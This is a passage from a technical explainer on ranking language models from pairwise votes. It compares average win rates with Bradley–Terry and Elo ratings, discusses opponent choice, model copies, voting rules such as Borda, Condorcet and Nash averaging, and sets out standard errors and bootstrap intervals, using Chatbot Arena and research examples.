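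In 1963, Bühlmann and Huber showed that this property is special to Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues explain the argument with three results in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Reversing all three still leaves each with one win and one loss. If only the number of wins matters for estimating strength, both sets of results must be equally probable whatever the strengths are. This requires A's odds against B times B's odds against C to equal A's odds against C. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from that rule.

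Ratings fitted with a curve other than Bradley–Terry's need not reproduce the averages exactly. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, for example, uses the normal distribution instead, though its fitted ratings are usually very similar to Bradley–Terry ratings.

We can also convert averages to ratings. Aldous and Kolesnik explain in *To stay discovered* (2018) that Bradley–Terry strengths can match essentially any possible list of averages. They attribute the result to Harry Joe, whose 1988 paper contains most of the proof. The exceptions are lists that are possible only if some group of models won every vote against the rest. Ratings can only approach these lists, as the rating gap between the two groups grows without limit. Aldous and Kolesnik know of no explicit formula for the conversion, so we have to calculate the ratings iteratively.

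Many tables of pair win rates can have the same averages. The Bradley–Terry fit is the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the results are. It therefore makes individual matchups no more predictable than the averages require. The fit lowers X's win rate against W from 90% to 88.6% because one can't tell from the averages alone that X did especially well in that matchup.

#### When the conditions fail on a real leaderboard

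The proof requires both methods to use the same models, votes and weights. Chatbot Arena's average win rate chart and its ratings did not meet these conditions, although they appeared on the same page:

| | Average win rate chart | Bradley–Terry ratings in the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every pair equal | every vote equal |
| Ties and "both are bad" | left out | half a win for each model |
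| Models | the top 25 | all models |

Any of these differences could change the order of two close models. For example, if X and W had six ties, equally weighted Bradley–Terry ratings that count a tie as half a win would rank S first, while the chart would still rank X first.

#### A test with 72 ranking methods

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares 72 ways of ranking models, including Bradley–Terry, Elo and the Borda count. It uses results on math problems instead of human votes. Twenty models attempted the 30 problems in each of four competitions, 80 times per problem. If only one of two models solved a problem on a given attempt, it won that comparison. If both or neither did, they tied.

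Every pair of models had the same number of comparisons, 2,400 per competition. The reference ranking ordered models by accuracy, the share of attempts a model got right. In each competition, 19 to 34 of the other methods gave exactly the same order. The average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means identical order, so a typical method ordered about 97% of model pairs the same way.

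For methods that give ties half credit, the agreement follows from arithmetic. If model *i* has accuracy c(i), its score against model *j* is

½ + (c(i) − c(j))/2

The average win rate ranks models in the same order as accuracy, and so does Bradley–Terry, by the proof above. In the hardest of the four competitions, the Bradley–Terry ranking matched the accuracy ranking exactly. Leaving out ties could change the order, because pairs would then have different numbers of decisive results.

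These data are much more complete than an arena's. A few voting rules, along with methods that weight problems by difficulty, disagreed most with the reference ranking, with correlations as low as 0.68.

### What unequal counts do to the ratings

If some pairs have more votes than others and the fit weights every vote equally, the ratings no longer have to match the averages. In the four-model table they come close:

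| Model | Average win rate | Pooled win rate | Rating, pairs weighted equally | Rating, votes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 65.0% | 54.1% | 356 | 347 |
| **S** | 64.3% | 53.9% | 352 | 346 |
| **Y** | 58.3% | 77.7% | 316 | 304 |
| **W** | 12.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 0 |

The ratings in the last column put Y third, although they use the same unweighted votes as the pooled win rate that put Y first. The fit accounts for each opponent's strength. Because 900 of Y's 1,100 votes are against W, the fit predicts 855 wins for Y without giving it a high rating.

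Following an argument by Firth, Hamilton and colleagues express this correction as a number of matches. They divide a model's expected number of wins by its average fitted win rate against all opponents to get its "effective matches." Based on the ratings in the last column, Y would win 57.7% of votes against an equal mix of opponents, so it would need 1,481 matches against that mix to get its 855 wins on average. Y's 1,100 votes are equivalent to more matches than that count because its schedule was easy, while X's 1,100 votes are equivalent to only 919 matches because its schedule was difficult.

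The correction works here because one set of strengths nearly reproduces all six pair win rates. Even so, X and S split their 900 votes evenly, which shrinks X's lead from about four rating points to less than one.

When the pairwise win rates don't fit a single scale, the pairs with the most votes can decide the ranking. In this invented example, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Vote counts are in brackets.

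| | vs. A | vs. B | vs. C | Average win rate | Rating, pairs weighted equally | Rating, votes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% (900) | 40% (100) | 50.0% | 12 | 46 |
| **B** | 40% (900) | – | 65% (100) | 52.5% | 23 | −11 |
| **C** | 60% (100) | 35% (100) | – | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |

The ratings rank B first, as the averages do, when each pair has equal weight, but last when each vote has equal weight. Ninety percent of B's votes are against A, which beats it, so the fit matches that pair closely and the other two less accurately. It predicts that B wins 48% of its votes against C, but B actually won 65%.

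With more votes in the same proportions, the ratings would settle on the same wrong order, because the problem is the weighting. Arena adopted inverse weights for its ratings to prevent this.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain why such conflicts are possible by counting the parameters that Bradley–Terry can adjust. Four models have six pairwise win rates, but Bradley–Terry has only three independent gaps in strength to fit them. With 50 models, it has 49 gaps to fit 1,225 win rates.

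Bradley–Terry has an advantage when votes are scarce because it can estimate missing win rates from shared opponents. Fang and colleagues note that counting methods such as the Borda count are quick to compute and robust, but do not use these indirect comparisons.

### Comparing the two scales

A gap in ratings always implies the same win rate between two models, but its effect on their averages depends on the opponents. The following table shows what happens to a model's average if its rating rises by 100 points and all its opponents have the same strength:

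| Opponents' ratings at the start | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the model's | 50.0% | 64.0% | 14.0 points |
| 200 points lower | 76.0% | 84.9% | 8.9 points |
| 400 points lower | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 points |

A model that already wins most of its votes has little room to improve its average. If all its opponents have the same rating, a model needs 63 more rating points to go from a 50% win rate to 59%, but 417 more to go from 90% to 99%. Average win rates can therefore make the best models look closer together than ratings do, especially if the list includes many weak models.

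Ratings can make the differences between models look larger than they are. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues' leaderboard listed 16 models with ratings from 1016 to 1217. If each model played the other 15 equally often, with ties counting as half a win, these ratings would imply average win rates from 38.0% to 67.5%. GPT-4-Turbo led the second-place model, the June version of GPT-4, by 64 rating points. This lead implies a difference of 9 percentage points in their average win rates and a 59% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo when the two play each other.

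Ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions, so a leaderboard has to choose a reference point. Chatbot Arena's code fixed the model LLaMA-13B at 800. The average win rate needs no reference point because the averages always center on 50%. Unlike the averages, ratings can show whether the whole list has improved, but only if the reference model stays the same and the comparisons linking it to the newer models are reliable.

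#### Models that never lose

A model that wins every vote has an average win rate of 100%, but it has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, because a higher rating always fits the votes better. For example, suppose A wins all ten of its votes against B. The probability of this result is 39% if A leads by 400 points, 91% if it leads by 800, and 99% if it leads by 1,200.

The same problem can affect models that have lost some votes. If X and S won every vote against Y and W, the gap between the two groups would be infinite, even if X and S had each won some votes against the other. Ford showed that the ratings are finite only if no group of models won every vote against the rest.

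Butler and Whelan give a method for finding these groups by following chains of wins. If A beat B and B beat C, there is a chain from A to C. If chains run in both directions between two models, the fitted win rate between them is above 0% and below 100%. If a chain runs in only one direction, the model at its start has a fitted win rate of 100% against the other. If no chain runs either way, the votes provide no basis for comparing the two, and any win rate fits equally well.

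Programs often avoid infinite ratings by adding a small penalty for extreme values, as the software that fitted Chatbot Arena's ratings does by default. The penalty pulls the ratings closer together, so they no longer reproduce the average win rates exactly. But Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof also covers ratings fitted with this penalty, and with equal weights the order stays the same.

Two undefeated models that were never compared with each other would both average 100%, even if one had beaten much stronger opponents. If every pair has votes, at most one model can average 100%.

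#### Predicting a single matchup

Unlike two average win rates, two Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings are enough to predict how often one model will beat the other. Suppose two models average 94.7% and 90.9% against the same much weaker opponents, all of equal strength. Their ratings are then 100 points apart, and the better model should win 64% of direct matches. Two models that average 53.8% and 50.0% are also 3.8 percentage points apart, but the better one should win only about 54% of direct matches.

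We therefore need to know the strengths of the opponents to predict from two models' averages how often one will beat the other. With the full list of averages, we could calculate the ratings and predict from those. If voters have compared the two models many times, their win rate against each other is usually a better guide, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve.

#### When different ratings mean a tie

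*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) combines ratings and averages in one method. The method learns from the data how a gap in ratings translates into a win rate, instead of assuming the Bradley–Terry curve. It adjusts the ratings and the curve in turn, fitting each to the other. The only restrictions are that the curve never falls as the gap grows and that the two competitors' win rates add up to 100%.

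Such a curve can have flat stretches. Suppose it gives 50% for any gap under 20 points and 80% for gaps between 200 and 400. If three models have ratings of 310, 300 and 0, the top two are even with each other, and both beat the third 80% of the time. The 10-point gap between the top two has no effect on any prediction, so ranking one above the other would be misleading.

Yamasaki therefore ranks competitors by their Borda count, which he calculates from the predicted win rates. The models with 310 and 300 points then tie, as they should. He considers this useful when there is too little data to separate two competitors. With a curve that always rises, such as Bradley–Terry's, the ratings and the predicted averages give the same ranking.

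He tested the method on simulated data and on results from English soccer, American baseball and men's professional tennis, and found that it could improve both predictions and rankings. However, the method can predict a win rate of exactly 0% if a competitor lost every match in part of the data. A single win by that competitor would then make the usual likelihood score for predictions infinitely bad.

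## How the choice of opponents changes the result

A model's average win rate depends on its opponents as well as on the model itself. The same model can average 70% against one set of opponents and 59% against another without any change to its answers. Changing the opponents can also reverse the order of two models, even if every vote between them stays the same.

### One model in three fields

If three models have Elo-scale ratings of 1200, 1100 and 1000, and votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the 1200-rated model beats the second model 64.0% of the time and the third 76.0%, for an average of 70.0%. If a model rated 1300 is added, the 1200-rated model wins 36.0% of the votes between them, and its average falls to 58.7%. If the added model is rated 800 instead, the average rises to 77.0%.

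| Model's rating | Original three | With a 1300 model | With an 800 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | – | 75.0% | – |
| 1200 | 70.0% | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| 1100 | 50.0% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| 1000 | 30.0% | 25.0% | 45.3% |
| 800 | – | – | 16.1% |

Average win rates from two dates or two websites are comparable only if they cover the same list of models. Arenas often add and retire models, so their lists seldom stay the same for long.

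The original three models are in the same order in every column. If we again add an imaginary match for each model against itself, all models face the same opponents, and each new opponent adds one win rate to every model's total. Under Bradley–Terry, the higher-rated of two models has a higher win rate against any given opponent, so each new opponent adds more to its total than to the lower-rated model's.

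This argument holds whenever the better of two models does at least as well as the other against every opponent, even if win rates don't follow the exact Bradley–Terry curve. If the better model does worse than the other against some opponent, their order can depend on which opponents are included.

### An example in which the order changes

In this invented example, A beats both of its rivals, but B beats C by much more than A does:

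| | vs. A | vs. B | vs. C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| **C** | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

B has the highest average win rate, although 60% of voters prefer A to B. Without C, A's average is 60% and B's is 40%.

Equally weighted Bradley–Terry ratings also put B first, because they always give the same order as the averages. With C's rating set to 0, B's is 204 and A's is 178. These ratings imply that B beats A 54% of the time, but B actually wins 40%.

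#### Adding copies

Companies often release several versions of a model that give very similar answers. Three of the five highest-ranked models in Moondra and colleagues' Arena data appear to be versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a new version is an exact copy of one already on the list, it wins half its votes against the original and has the same win rates against everyone else. Copies change the A–B–C example as follows:

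| Field | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60.0% | 65.0% | 25.0% | B |
| plus one copy of A | 56.7% | 56.7% | 30.0% | tie |
| plus two copies of A | 55.0% | 52.5% | 32.5% | A |
| plus one copy of B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | tie |
| plus one copy of C | 60.0% | 73.3% | 33.3% | B |

Adding a copy of either A or B helps A relative to B. A wins 50% of the time against a copy of A and 60% against a copy of B, while B wins only 40% and 50%. B could therefore lose its lead if its maker released a second version of it. Only a copy of C, which B beats 90% of the time, helps B.

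Copies can also distort predictions from ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B on the list, Elo ratings predict that A beats C only 63% of the time, because the many close results involving B outweigh the one lopsided result in the fit.

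#### Borda and Condorcet

Ten voters who each rank all three models could produce the win rates in the A–B–C example:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. B gets 13 points, A gets 12 and C gets 5. Dividing by the maximum of 20 gives 65%, 60% and 25%, the same as the average win rates.

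A is the Condorcet winner because a majority, the six of ten voters who rank it first, prefers it to each rival. A can still lose under the Borda count, because its score also depends on how low the other four voters rank it.

The example also shows that the Borda count lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Removing C changes no voter's ranking of A and B, but it moves the lead from B to A. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking and respect unanimous preferences. He proved that with three or more options, such a rule can have this property only if it always copies the same voter's ranking.

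Deciding every pair by majority vote doesn't avoid the problem, because the majorities may not form a ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) cites the classic case of three people who rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No option beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, and all three average win rates are 50%.

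#### Which model should win?

B is a reasonable winner if the leaderboard is for people who might be using any of the listed models. Its answers beat those of a randomly chosen rival 65% of the time, compared with 60% for A. None of the ten voters ranks B last, while four rank A last. A majority rule would ignore these differences, because it treats a 51% win the same as a 99% win.

The Borda count is also consistent across groups of voters. If B has the highest count among English speakers and among everyone else, it has the highest count overall. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no deterministic voting rule can guarantee this and also always pick the Condorcet winner. On an arena, the guarantee holds for average win rates only if each group's share of the votes is the same for every pair of models.

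For someone choosing between A and B, however, C doesn't matter, and 60% of voters prefer A.

A large margin may also mean only that a difference is easy to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyzes a case much like the A–B–C example, in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time and B beats C about 88% of the time. A's answers are the best and C's the worst, but voters easily notice C's flaws when they compare it with B and mostly miss them when they compare it with A. This could happen if A's advantage is a subtle point of accuracy that takes effort to check. All three majorities pick the better model, but Bradley–Terry, and therefore the average, puts B first. More votes wouldn't help, because votes alone can't show whether a 60% win reflects a small difference in quality or a large one that people overlook.

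### How often this happens with human votes

Published evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests that changing the opponents can reverse the order of two models, but that departures from a single scale of strength are fairly small. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of Arena models and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time, which made it the Condorcet winner. Three weak models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, still formed a cycle, which can affect their average win rates.

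Xing tested whether such irregularities are larger than chance would produce. The data contained 57,477 Arena contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs that had at least 100 decisive votes and were linked to each other, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The test relies on odds multiplying under Bradley–Terry. In the A–B–C example, A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1 and B's odds against C are 9 to 1, so A's odds against C should be 13.5 to 1, but they are 1.5 to 1. Xing takes the logarithm of the odds for every pair, finds the strengths that best fit these log odds, and treats the remainder as the cyclic part. Its size is measured as a share of the total squared log odds.

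This share was 4.2% in the Arena votes. With random noise alone, it would average 2.5% and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200. The estimated excess over noise was largest for coding prompts.

The share can be well above zero even when there are no cycles. In the A–B–C example it is 31%, although A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The Arena figure is far smaller, and noise alone would produce more than half of it. But the average hides large differences between pairs, and the test covers only 74 of the 496 possible pairs of 32 models (15%). The test therefore can't show whether the leading model beats every other one.

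Xing also cautions that combining the votes across many prompts and people can itself create a cyclic part, so inattentive voters are only one possible explanation for it.

In other kinds of data, the Condorcet winner often also has the highest average win rate. Lanctot and colleagues ranked eight game-playing programs, treating each of 54 Atari games as a voter. The program Rainbow was the Condorcet winner and came first under all nine voting rules they tried, including the Borda count. In results for 25 language models on eight practical tasks, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and also came first every time.

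#### Votes by AI judges

Cycles also appear when AI models judge, but they may reflect the judge's inconsistency more than people's preferences. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes two kinds of contradiction. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it may rate A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefer A to C.

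Huang and colleagues try to reduce such contradictions by rewording each prompt several times and having the judge compare all the models on each version. They discard the versions that produce too many cycles before calculating a ranking. The remaining verdicts are more consistent, but the ranking leaves out the prompts on which the judge was least reliable, which may be the ones where the models are hardest to compare.

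### Disagreement among voters and tasks

A single average can also hide groups of voters with different favorites. Moondra and colleagues argue that this makes global leaderboards misleading, though their evidence varies in strength.

One paper reports that 72% of decisive Arena votes cancel out, meaning each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair. (Its summary puts the share at nearly two-thirds.) A share this high is normal when models are close, even if all voters have identical tastes and their votes differ only by chance. If one model wins 64% of the votes on a pair, the other model's 36% cancel an equal number of the winner's votes, so 72% cancel in total. A 100-point rating gap implies the same 64% win rate.

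They also cite a 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site in May 2026 and convert it to a 53% chance that the first model wins, though on the usual Elo scale the chance is 57%. With a gap this small, the global ranking can't predict individual votes well, but the gap doesn't show why.

The differences between language groups are more informative. The overall top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average in separate rankings for each language family. Noise in the smaller groups probably explains only part of this movement, because voters who share a language tend to agree.

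Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. They fitted 389 rankings for different languages, tasks and combinations of the two, then searched for a few that together "cover" most votes. A ranking covers a vote if the probability it gives the actual winner of winning is at least a chosen threshold. At the same threshold, five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21%.

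This comparison favors the set of five rankings because a vote needs to match only one of them, and that one is chosen after the vote is known. Even if voters chose at random, two exactly opposite rankings could cover nearly every vote between models with a large enough gap. A fairer test would use the prompt's language and task to select a ranking, then predict votes that were not used to fit the rankings.

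The simplest response is to calculate the average win rate separately for each language or task. If model A leads for coding and model B leads for creative writing, two averages are more useful than one. But each average would be based on fewer votes, and readers would have to decide which one applies to them.

### Other ways to choose or weight opponents

Leaderboard designers can make scores depend less on an arbitrary list of opponents by changing the opponents or their weights, or by replacing the average with a different calculation.

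#### One fixed opponent

A site can compare every model with the same opponent and publish the win rates, as OpenAI's GDPval does with human professionals. Adding a new model then doesn't change the existing scores. With 50 models, one of which is the fixed opponent, the site needs votes on only 49 pairs instead of 1,225.

However, the result depends on which opponent is fixed. In the A–B–C example, if C is the fixed opponent, B comes first with a 90% win rate against it, ahead of A with 60%. If B is the fixed opponent, A comes first with 60%. If A is the fixed opponent, B and C tie at 40%, although B beats C 90% of the time.

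Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this problem in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model with a reference model. The judge's preferences contained cycles, so changing the reference could change the ranking. A very weak or very strong reference also separates models poorly, because nearly all of them beat the weak one or lose to the strong one almost every time.

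#### Only the leading models

Limiting the field to strong models removes easy wins, though the cutoff is arbitrary. Chatbot Arena's chart kept only the top 25 models. In the A–B–C example, keeping only the top two would put A first.

Nanson's rule, a 19th-century voting method, uses the average Borda count as the cutoff. It removes every option below the average, recalculates, and repeats until one option or a tie remains. In the example, C's 25% is below the mean of 50%, so the rule removes C first, and A then beats B. The rule never removes a Condorcet winner, because such an option wins more than half its votes against every other option and so always averages over 50%.

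Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on math problems, and the versions of Nanson's rule they included were among those that differed most from a ranking by accuracy. When they combined all four competitions but used only one attempt per problem, one version had a correlation of 0.892 with its own full-data ranking, the highest of any method. Its correlation with the accuracy ranking was only 0.807, while the best methods reached 0.865. A rule can therefore give stable rankings that do not closely match accuracy, the usual measure of quality.

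#### Weights by usage

The average could also weight each opponent by how many people use it. It would then estimate how likely a randomly chosen user is to prefer the model's answer to one from the model they use now, provided voters and users have similar tastes.

If we include a 50% match against itself for each model, A's lead over B in the example is

10 × (share of people using A or B) − 30 × (share using C)

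in percentage points. A leads if fewer than a quarter of people use C. With a 10% share for C, A scores 55.5% and B 49.5%. The ordinary average effectively gives C a third of the weight, which is why B leads.

Weighting opponents by usage requires reliable usage figures for every model, and popularity depends on price and marketing as well as quality. A model's score could also change because people switched between two of its rivals. Each model's vote count is not a good substitute for usage figures, because it depends on the site's sampling policy.

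#### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that finds the weights from the win rates. It uses a game in which two players each choose a mix of models, aiming for the highest average log odds against the other's mix. There is always a mix that no other mix can beat on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. A model's score, called its Nash average, is its average log odds against this mix.

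Balduzzi and colleagues show how the choice of opponents changes average win rate, using three models in a cycle where each beats the next 99% of the time. All three have an average win rate of 50%. Adding a copy of one model raises the average win rate of the model that beats it to 66% and lowers that of the model that loses to it to 34%. Nash averaging splits the copied model's weight between the two copies, so all four models have the same score.

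In the A–B–C example, A beats every other model, so the unbeatable mix consists entirely of A. B and C then tie, because both win 40% against A. Nash averaging therefore gives no weight to B's 90% win rate against C, or to any other result that doesn't involve A.

The same thing happens with real data. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games, with one side choosing players and the other choosing the hardest games for them. The human tied for first with the best programs, which suggested that the full set of games favored the programs' strengths. But when Lanctot and colleagues did the same with eight programs, only four of the 54 games got any weight. After they added a human and a program that moves at random, four games again got weight, but only one was from the original four.

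On the eight practical tasks for language models, Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first. With those weights, GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

Scores can also jump after a tiny change in the votes. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three models have tied scores while the third narrowly beats the first. Once the first gains a slight edge over the third, all the weight moves to the first, and the second model's score falls from the equivalent of a 50% win rate to 18%. They acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user and call it "a harsh master."

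#### Smaller weights for copies

If copies are the main concern, reducing their weight is a simpler remedy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as well known for its sensitivity to near-copies and presents a solution from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025).

Procaccia and colleagues studied the Bradley–Terry scores that developers use to train chatbots. Their method gives an answer less weight the more it resembles other answers in the data. They proved that, with this weighting, adding a near-copy of an answer changes the scores only slightly. The weighted scores are related to a weighted average win rate in the same way that ordinary Bradley–Terry scores are related to the ordinary average.

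If two copies of A were added to the A–B–C example, each of the three versions of A would get a third of one model's weight. If each model's average also included a match against itself, B would score 60.0% and A 56.7%, the same as without the copies.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on AI-written answers to a single prompt, with AI models as the voters. Near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The test shows that the method works as designed, but without human data it doesn't show how much the method would change a public leaderboard.

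The method needs a measure of similarity. For short texts, a program can turn each answer into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. Deciding how much two versions of a model count as copies is harder, since they may behave alike in conversation and differently in coding. The ranking also still depends on which models are included. C isn't a copy of any other model, so B still leads when C is included and A leads when it isn't.

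#### Including the prompts in the game

Prompts can be redundant too. If thousands of visitors ask for the same kind of poem, the models that write it best get a higher average over votes. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third player to the game, who chooses tasks and scores points when the two models' results differ.

One rating method finds a pattern of play in which players would gain as little as possible by switching to any fixed choice. It first minimizes the largest gain from switching, fixes that value, and then repeats this for the remaining choices. A model's rating is what a player would gain by switching to always choosing that model, which is at most zero. Copying a model or a task doesn't change any rating.

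Marris and colleagues tried this on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Each had its own strengths; Claude did well at writing code, for example, and Gemini at summarizing. A simple average would have ranked the four, but their order would depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

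Deviation ratings could not be computed from Chatbot Arena's votes because the method needs results for every model on each prompt, and each prompt there has answers from only two. With only a table of win rates and no tasks, deviation ratings essentially reduce to Nash averaging.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a similar game and get the missing comparisons from an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They warn that the judge may favor its own answers and that the results aren't an objective assessment of the models. Human votes would be expensive because comparing 50 models on 1,000 prompts would take over 1.2 million votes, even with only one vote for each pair of models on each prompt.

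A simulation shows why redundant prompts could matter in the long run. Each simulated model had several separate skills, and every new model had to get the highest rating. Under Elo ratings, successive models specialized in whichever skill the prompts tested most, while under the game-based ratings they kept improving at a range of skills. The average win rate would create the same incentive as Elo, because a model raises it fastest by improving at the most common kind of prompt. The simulation assumes that developers care only about ratings, so it probably overstates the effect.

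#### Soft Condorcet Optimization

If the Condorcet winner should always come first, a leaderboard can use the Kemeny–Young voting rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. With 100 votes on each pair in the A–B–C example, the order A, B, C contradicts 40 + 40 + 10 = 90 votes, and B, A, C contradicts 110. Checking every order quickly becomes impractical, because 16 models already have about 21 trillion possible orders.

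*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) approximates this rule with ratings. Each vote adds a penalty between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the loser's rating is far above the winner's and close to 0 if it is far below. The method adjusts the ratings to minimize the total penalty. In Bradley–Terry, the penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit, so a lopsided result can affect the ratings much more.

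Lanctot and colleagues give an example with five voters. Three rank the options P, Q, R, and two rank them Q, R, P. P beats each rival by three votes to two and averages 60%, while Q averages 70% because everyone prefers it to R. Elo puts Q first, and Soft Condorcet Optimization puts P first. They proved that Soft Condorcet Optimization always gives a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival head to head, the highest allowed rating if the calculation finds the smallest possible penalty.

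The method isn't certain to find the Condorcet winner, because the calculation can stop at a set of ratings that no small change would improve. In tests on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources, it put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time in every size group up to 500 options, but only 56% of the time with more than 500.

The method also predicted results in Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, slightly better than Elo. Using a record of about 31,000 games and 53,000 players, it misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each new game, compared with 8.34 for Elo.

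Its ratings only determine an order, so a reader can't convert the gap between two models' ratings into a win rate. It also disregards most of B's advantage in the A–B–C example, where A would still come first even if B won every vote against C.

The method is still used to combine results from many tests. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to rank 16 algorithms, counting each game's results as one ballot that ranks all 16. An arena vote compares only two models, so differences in the number of votes per pair could still affect the order below the Condorcet winner unless the site gives every pair the same weight.

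## How precise the average is and how well it predicts

A leaderboard calculates its averages from a limited number of votes, so another set of votes on the same models would give slightly different figures. In the four-model table, X's average of 65.0% has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. X leads S by only 0.7 points, so the votes don't show which of the two is better.

### The standard error

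If a model wins a share *p* of its *n* decisive votes against one opponent, and the votes are independent, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. Each pair has its own votes, so the variances add up across opponents. The average divides the sum of the shares by M − 1, which gives

standard error = √(the sum, over all opponents, of p(1 − p)/n) / (M − 1)

For X, the terms are:

| Opponent | Win rate | Votes | p(1 − p)/n | Share of the total |
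|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | 900 | 0.00028 | 8% |
| Y | 55% | 100 | 0.00248 | 68% |
| W | 90% | 100 | 0.00090 | 25% |

The terms add up to 0.00365. The square root is 0.060, and a third of that gives a standard error of 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 61.1% to 68.9%.

Two-thirds of the variance comes from the 100 votes against Y. Another 100 votes against Y would cut the standard error to 1.6 points, while another 100 against S would leave it at 2.0. If the site had spread X's 1,100 votes evenly over the three opponents, the standard error would be 1.3 points. The best possible split, with fewer votes for the lopsided match against W, also gives 1.3.

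X's pooled win rate has a standard error of only 1.5 points because most of its weight is on the 900 votes against S, but it estimates a different quantity from the average win rate.

When the votes are evenly spread across opponents, the standard error is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the model's total number of decisive votes. A model with 100 votes against each of 49 opponents therefore has a standard error of at most about 0.7 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many votes.

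A vote between X and S raises one average and lowers the other, so it moves the gap twice as far as it moves either average. The variance of that pair therefore counts four times in the standard error calculation for the lead. The standard error of X's lead over S is 3.0 points, more than four times the lead itself. The site would need about 170,000 votes in the same proportions, instead of 2,200, for a lead of this size to be significant at the usual 5% level.

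The formula can make an average look more precise than it is. If a model won all ten of its votes against an opponent, p(1 − p) is zero, as if its win rate were known exactly. But a model that really wins 80% of the time would still win ten votes in a row about 11% of the time. Votes also aren't fully independent, and related votes carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Chatbot Arena's first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 people, and each WMT screen produced ten comparisons in which the same judge assessed the same sentence.

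### Intervals for scores and for ranks

The bootstrap is another way to measure precision. It draws votes at random from the actual votes, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. It then recalculates the averages and repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's averages is its 95% confidence interval. For a simple average, this interval is close to the one from the formula, but a site can also resample whole visitors instead of single votes to account for visitors who vote many times.

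The same samples also give intervals for ranks. Koehn recorded each system's rank in 1,000 samples, removed the 25 best and 25 worst, and reported the remaining range. Ranks need their own intervals because they depend on every model's score. A model with a precise score can have a wide range of ranks if many other models have similar scores. W, however, is certain to be last in the four-model table.

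Arena's rank spread comes from the confidence intervals of the scores instead. Its rule gives X, S and Y the same spread, 1 to 3, when applied to the averages in the four-model table. Y could truly rank first only if it had been unlucky in the votes and both X and S had been lucky. It would come first in about 2% of bootstrap samples, so Koehn's method would probably give it a range of 2 to 3.

Koehn also tried working out ranks from a separate significance test on each pair. If a system is significantly worse than two others and indistinguishable from three, its rank is somewhere from 3 to 6. He compared the two methods in 400 simulated contests between 15 systems, where he knew the true order:

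| Judgments | Range size, pair tests | Range size, bootstrap | True rank outside range, pair tests | True rank outside range, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
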